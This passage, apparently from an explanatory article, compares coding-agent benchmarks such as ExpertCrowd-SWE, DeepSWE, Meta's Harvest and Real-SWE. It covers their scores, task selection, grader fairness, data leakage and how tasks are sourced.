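| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 1.0% |

Luck could easily explain the gap between the top two, but not the gap between DeepSeek's two results. DeepSeek was level with the leaders on DeepSWE, but here it finished sixth and got full credit on 3% of its runs. The two benchmarks use different scaffolds and tasks, which may be enough to explain this. DeepSWE's tasks and reference solutions have also been public since May, so newer models may have trained on them, though nobody has shown that this happened.

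Scores are also low partly because the researchers chose the final 100 tasks for being difficult for current models. Like the mined benchmarks that keep only tasks models fail, a set chosen this way tends to collect tasks with faulty graders. On the hardest task, an addition to a compiler called CirC, all seven models scored between 2.3% and 2.7%. The task could be very hard, or it could be that few solutions other than the author's can satisfy its grader. Task authors were warned that five zeros in a row can mean a broken grader. A senior engineer checked every task, but an independent audit of the graders is left for future work.

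How the researchers handled unfinished runs matters too. They excluded and reran any run that hit the limit on steps or output, which happened to 55 runs by Gemini 3.8 Flash and 27 by Claude Opus 5.5. By contrast, Epoch AI explains that a run that times out on DeepSWE counts as a failure.

ExpertCrowd-SWE has the stronger protection against leakage. Toptal keeps 76 of the 100 tasks private, and the researchers compared all 100 with about 500,000 task records from 93 public datasets and found no duplicates. The repositories are public, though, so models will have seen most of the surrounding code.

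### A company's own work

Private company benchmarks also take tasks from history, but outsiders can't read that history. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's Harvest, a benchmark of 132 tasks made from Meta developers' sessions with an AI coding assistant. Each request is exactly what the developer typed, and the oracle patch is the change the developer then merged.

Meta can't restore old commits the way SWE-bench does, because most of its code is in one huge repository, its search tools index only the current version, and its compilers expire after 30 days to a year. Its pipeline instead reverses a single change in the current code. As developers build on a change, it becomes impossible to reverse cleanly, so Meta has to keep rebuilding the benchmark with newer tasks. This keeps the tasks recent, but scores from different editions are based on different tasks.

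The pipeline finds tests that the change affects and runs them three times on the reversed code. Only the third result counts, because the first runs often fail for reasons unrelated to the code. Language models filter out requests that no test could check, such as requests to explain code.

The resulting mix of tasks looks very different from SWE-bench's. Refactoring and new features are the largest groups, and no type of work makes up more than a quarter. RDEL's newsletter article on the paper, *How well do public benchmarks predict AI coding agent performance in production?*, reports that 47.7% of the tasks are in Hack, Meta's own language, and 18.9% are in Python. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 58.2%, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied at 57.1%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lowest at 42.9%. The benchmark's 132 tasks are too few to rank the top three.

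Harvest has its own selection problem. Each task comes from a session in which the developer typed one request, kept code that an AI assistant wrote, and merged it. The assistant had therefore already done at least part of every task, and work it couldn't handle was excluded. The best model still resolved only 58.2% of the tasks, which is surprising. Developers may have corrected the assistant's code by hand before merging it, or the tests may reject other good solutions.

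*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) relaxes one of these limits by joining sessions that serve the same goal, for example when a developer plans a change in one session and makes it in another. About 14% of its tasks span more than one session. Companies will have plenty of sessions to draw on. At the fintech company Ramp, an internal agent already produces about 30% of the merged pull requests in the main repositories, according to InfoQ's *Ramp Builds Internal Coding Agent That Powers 30% of Engineering Pull Requests* (2026).

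Companies can also license their code to a benchmark builder. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) has ten tasks from private codebases, covering work such as billing, taxes and moving customers to a new system. Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code scored highest, at 38.8%. Each combination of model and scaffold attempted each task eight times, which reduces the effect of chance on each task's result, but one unusual task still makes up a tenth of the score.

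Meta has good reason to want accurate results, because it uses them to decide which models its developers get. But it can't release the code, so outsiders can't check the benchmark for the kinds of faults that audits found in Verified and Pro.

### What each source is good for

| | Mined from public history | Deleted code | Written by engineers | Private company work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Somebody needed the change, but filters distort the mix | Real code, artificial job | Plausible requests, chosen to be hard | Closest to daily work at that company |
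| Human effort | High by hand, low with agents | Under an hour for 24 projects | Dozens of engineers | Low once the pipeline exists |
| Tasks | 2,294 in SWE-bench, 32,079 in SWE-rebench V2 | 200, from 3,825 environments | 113 and 100 | 132 at Meta, 10 in Real-SWE |
| Fairness of grading | Tests made for one solution | Names supplied, but test details may be missing | Tests made for any solution, little outside checking | Tests made for one solution, no outside checking |
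| Leakage | Fix is public | Code is public | Low until the solutions spread | Low while the code stays private |
| Builder's interest | Varies | One of the groups involved, Huawei, also develops AI | Datacurve sells data, Toptal sells engineers' time | The company wants the right tool |

The best argument for taking tasks from history is that nobody designed them as tests. People who set out to write challenging tasks choose work that looks difficult, and would not propose anything as small as the Django username fix. Toptal encouraged its engineers to combine two kinds of work in one task, such as concurrency and logging, because a task with only one is usually too easy. Datacurve admits that DeepSWE has too little bug-hunting and refactoring, although engineers spend a lot of their time on both.

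This argument is stronger for history than for the benchmarks built from it. The filters behind SWE-bench Verified left mostly bug fixes, with a large share from Django. A builder who wants variety has to preserve it through every filter, wherever the tasks come from.

For ranking the strongest models, written tasks now look better than public tasks mined from history, since the best agents solve nearly all of Verified and may remember some of the fixes. Written tasks are a poor guide to how often an agent will succeed at ordinary work, because they are chosen to be difficult. A company that wants to estimate that success rate should test agents on its own past changes. Shayanfar and colleagues suggest that it also record the changes that lack a usable request or test, because dropping them without a record could make the benchmark easier than the real work.

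Builders can also combine these approaches. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) takes its bugs from real pull requests whose authors had to run the software and study its logs to find the cause. The requests read like user reports, so an agent has to do the same investigation. For new features, a validation agent follows recipes from experts to write tests suited to each submitted solution. This should accept designs that fixed tests would not anticipate, but two agents may then face different tests on the same task, and one could score higher only because its tests were more lenient.
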